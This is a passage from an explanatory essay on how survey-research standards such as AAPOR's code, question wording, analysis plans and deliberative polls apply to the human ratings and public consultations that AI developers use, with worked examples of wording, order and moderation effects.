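Under the June 2026 version of the code, members must also publish the instructions they give a chatbot interviewer, state which tasks AI performed, and explain how people checked its work. They may not call AI-generated answers a poll or a survey. These rules would make a study like Anthropic's interviews with Claude users easier to judge, but readers would still need the transcripts to see which follow-up questions each person was asked, and transcripts are hard to anonymise.

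The main gap is that the code requires pollsters to disclose question wording only for results they publish, so a pollster could try a hundred wordings and disclose one. This might break the code's ban on knowingly choosing methods that give misleading conclusions, but readers of the published poll would see no sign of it.

A *push poll* is a different abuse, in which a campaign spreads claims about an opponent while pretending to do research. In a statement that dates from 2007, AAPOR (2022) lists typical signs: a few questions about one candidate, uniformly negative descriptions, evasive answers about who is calling, and many thousands of calls. Slanted content alone is weak evidence of a push poll, because campaigns also test hostile messages in genuine surveys, usually of 400 to 1,500 people. The number of calls helps identify a push poll because each extra call can persuade another person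 but adds little to a survey's accuracy once the sample is large enough. A large sample is weaker evidence in online studies of AI, where a company can interview tens of thousands of people cheaply and for honest reasons.

AAPOR can investigate complaints about its members' work, but an AI company that collects ratings may have no AAPOR members on the project and may not consider the ratings opinion research.

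### OpenAI's documents as survey documentation

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF is partly survey research, because it collects, filters and combines human judgements. They read OpenAI's public technical reports, product documents and system cards (reports that accompany new models) from 2017 onwards, focusing on how the company selected raters and what it told them. They conclude that current practice does not meet survey standards for establishing what the ratings measure, which population the raters represent, and how to combine and interpret their answers. In their view, the company discloses too little for outsiders to judge whether its models reflect a range of values.

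OpenAI published a good deal about InstructGPT in 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) includes screenshots of the rating screen and the results of a satisfaction survey answered by 19 raters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, published labelling instructions, and ran a voluntary survey of the raters' backgrounds. This covers a fair part of AAPOR's list. But the instructions changed during the project, so anyone checking whether their wording affected the ratings would need to know which version applied to each comparison.

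AAPOR's members must also disclose what they pay participants. The public learned from the press what some of the workers behind ChatGPT were paid. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite a 2023 *Time* report that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers paid less than $2 an hour to make the model less toxic.

A developer could reply that its raters are not a sample of the public and only apply company policy, as Coyne's first model allows. Defining a population would then matter less, but the instructions would matter more because they would contain the policy. A developer would have a better case for withholding details that would help people get around a safety rule. That might justify redacting some examples from the instructions, but hardly withholding the whole document.

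### Taking choices away from the question-setter

Some safeguards can be built into the study itself. A question can mention both sides of an issue in a few extra words, although the 2015 polls suggest that this can move answers as well as balance them. A stronger protection is to use several wordings and publish every result, because picking the most favorable result is misleading even when wording has no effect. Suppose true support for a rule is 50% and a question-setter puts each wording to 1,000 people. By chance alone, the highest of ten results would average about 52.4%, and the highest of a hundred about 54%.

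Someone must still decide what to do when the wordings disagree. One rule would be to act only if a majority supports the proposal under every wording. Ashcroft's three wordings all produced majorities against independence, so the choice between them would not have changed the outcome. In the 2021 experiment the choice could have changed it, because support was above half under one wording and below half under another. Requiring agreement protects against a slanted question, but it also favours inaction.

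An *analysis plan* fixed in advance limits what the question-setter can do after seeing the answers. Three cut-offs, two ways of treating "don't know", two weighting schemes and two aggregation rules produce 24 results from the same data. If researchers deposit a dated plan in a public registry, readers can see which result they promised to report. Writing the plan takes perhaps a day. It should include any pilot results, since these may have influenced the choices it fixes.

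Randomising the order of options is easy on a screen, and it stops an organiser from giving a favourite the best position. Order can still affect a particular decision, especially in a small group. In the earlier example, three of five residents prefer project b, and each resident approves their favourite but approves the other project only if it appears first. With an independent random order for each resident, b wins half the time, the projects tie 31% of the time, and a wins 19% of the time. With 500 residents split in the same proportion, b is practically certain to win.

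Adding more people does not always help, because randomisation can spread the effect of order evenly across people without removing it. In the invented vote on political opinions, 54 people put the assistant's own view first but also accept a balanced account, while the other 46 accept only the balanced account. If each of the 54 has an even chance of seeing the balanced account first, about 27 of them approve it. The balanced account then wins by about 73 to 54, although most people prefer the assistant's own view. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou's anchoring theorem gives reason to expect such cases under almost any approval-based rule. A better remedy here is to show both options together before anyone answers.

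Letting participants write the options reduces the question-setter's control over the agenda, but the opening words, examples and moderation still shape what participants write, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's consultations showed. It can also give control to whoever is best organised, as UKIP's supporters were in 2015. Inviting only a random sample of people to propose options can prevent this, but it excludes volunteers who may know more about the subject.

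### Vetting the briefing

In a deliberative poll, both the briefing and the questions need checking. In James Fishkin's method, an advisory group that includes people from opposing sides reviews the briefing for accuracy and balance. Participants then talk in moderated small groups and question experts who disagree. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, held such a forum on AI chatbots with more than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States.

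Majorities in the forum accepted chatbots that behave in a human-like way or use past conversations, as long as users are informed. A developer cannot infer from this that people would accept either practice if users would probably overlook the notice. The critics' complaint about agendas also applies, because even though an advisory group can correct a one-sided briefing on human-like chatbots, participants may care more about a subject that the sponsor did not choose.

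Organisers can measure the forum's effect by giving the same questionnaires to a similar group that does not deliberate. Suppose support for a rule rises from 50% to 62% among participants and from 50% to 55% in the comparison group. The forum then accounts for about seven points of the rise, and news or repeated questioning accounts for the other five. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the briefing from that of the discussion. To do that, an organiser could give random groups different briefings, each approved as balanced, and check whether they reach the same conclusion.

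Deliberation costs far more than the other safeguards. At the $14 an hour used in the earlier estimate, paying 1,000 people for six hours would cost $84,000, compared with $7,000 for half an hour of rating. Moderators, experts and translation would add to that, so the method suits a few contested decisions rather than routine training data.

### What open data lets outsiders check

Open data has already exposed some design effects. For example, OpenAI's published prompts show that none of the responses participants judged for a question about immigrants and jobs answered yes. But how much outsiders can check depends on which files they get.

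| Published material | What outsiders can do with it | What they still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Votes or ratings | Recalculate the result with other cut-offs or aggregation rules | What participants thought they were answering |
| Instructions and screens | Repeat the study with different wording | Whether the question-setter tried other versions |
| Rejected items, with reasons | Check whether moderators removed one view more often | Which ideas the examples discouraged |
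| Drafts and pilot results | Compare the final question with the alternatives | What people decided without writing it down |

Seeing only the accepted proposals can give a false picture of what participants proposed. Suppose participants propose 100 rules that would let assistants share political views and 100 that would forbid it. Moderators keep 20 of the first kind and 40 of the second. Someone who sees only the accepted rules would conclude that twice as many proposals opposed sharing views as supported it. The full list would show that the proposals were evenly divided and that moderators kept one side's twice as often. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could have an innocent explanation, such as more duplicates on one side. Checking this requires the text of each rejected proposal and the reason moderators removed it.

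Publishing everything can expose participants. Under AAPOR's code, researchers should consider whether someone could use readily available AI tools to identify people from anonymised data. Written remarks are especially risky because a few details about a job and a town may identify their author. A developer could publish the votes and let approved researchers read the remarks under a confidentiality agreement. This is safer, but it lets the developer influence who checks its work unless somebody else approves the researchers.

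### Who could test the questions for AI developers?

Outsiders who study developers' methods mostly work from what the companies choose to publish. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), for example, surveyed public documentation for OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Such audits usually come after a company has collected its data, so fixing a question then means collecting answers again.

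Survey researchers have the skills to step in earlier, and some are already moving into the field. At AAPOR's conference in May, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) taught a course on applying survey methods to training data, *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*. The AI rules in AAPOR's code also date from 2026, as does Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's framework for auditing raters' working conditions. D'Alonzo and colleagues call for much stronger standards of transparency and scrutiny. These are proposals for better methods and fuller disclosure, but none gives a tester a legal duty to publish its views on a question, as the Electoral Commission has.

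Several kinds of organisation could do the testing. University survey centres have the expertise but would need access and funding. Companies that recruit participants, such as Prolific, where Gordon works, could run a test within days, but AI developers are among their customers. A public body would be more independent of the developers but not of the government, which matters if the question concerns political speech. One solution would be for developers to pay into a common fund, and for a separate board to choose the tester and pay it from that fund.

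The tester would probably only advise. Writing for Scottish Constitutional Futures (2013), the legal scholar Aileen McHarg defended this arrangement for referendums, arguing that wording a question requires judgement and that elected politicians should answer for the decision. Governments had followed all of the Commission's advice up to then. An AI company doesn't face voters, so it might ignore unwelcome advice more easily. Publishing the tester's opinion and the company's reply before data collection starts would at least show whether the company had followed the advice.

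Time is another obstacle. The Electoral Commission needs up to 12 weeks to assess a referendum question, while a developer may revise its rating instructions several times during one project. A tester could limit advance review to the few questions that settle contested policy, such as whether assistants should share political views, and later inspect a random sample of the routine instructions.
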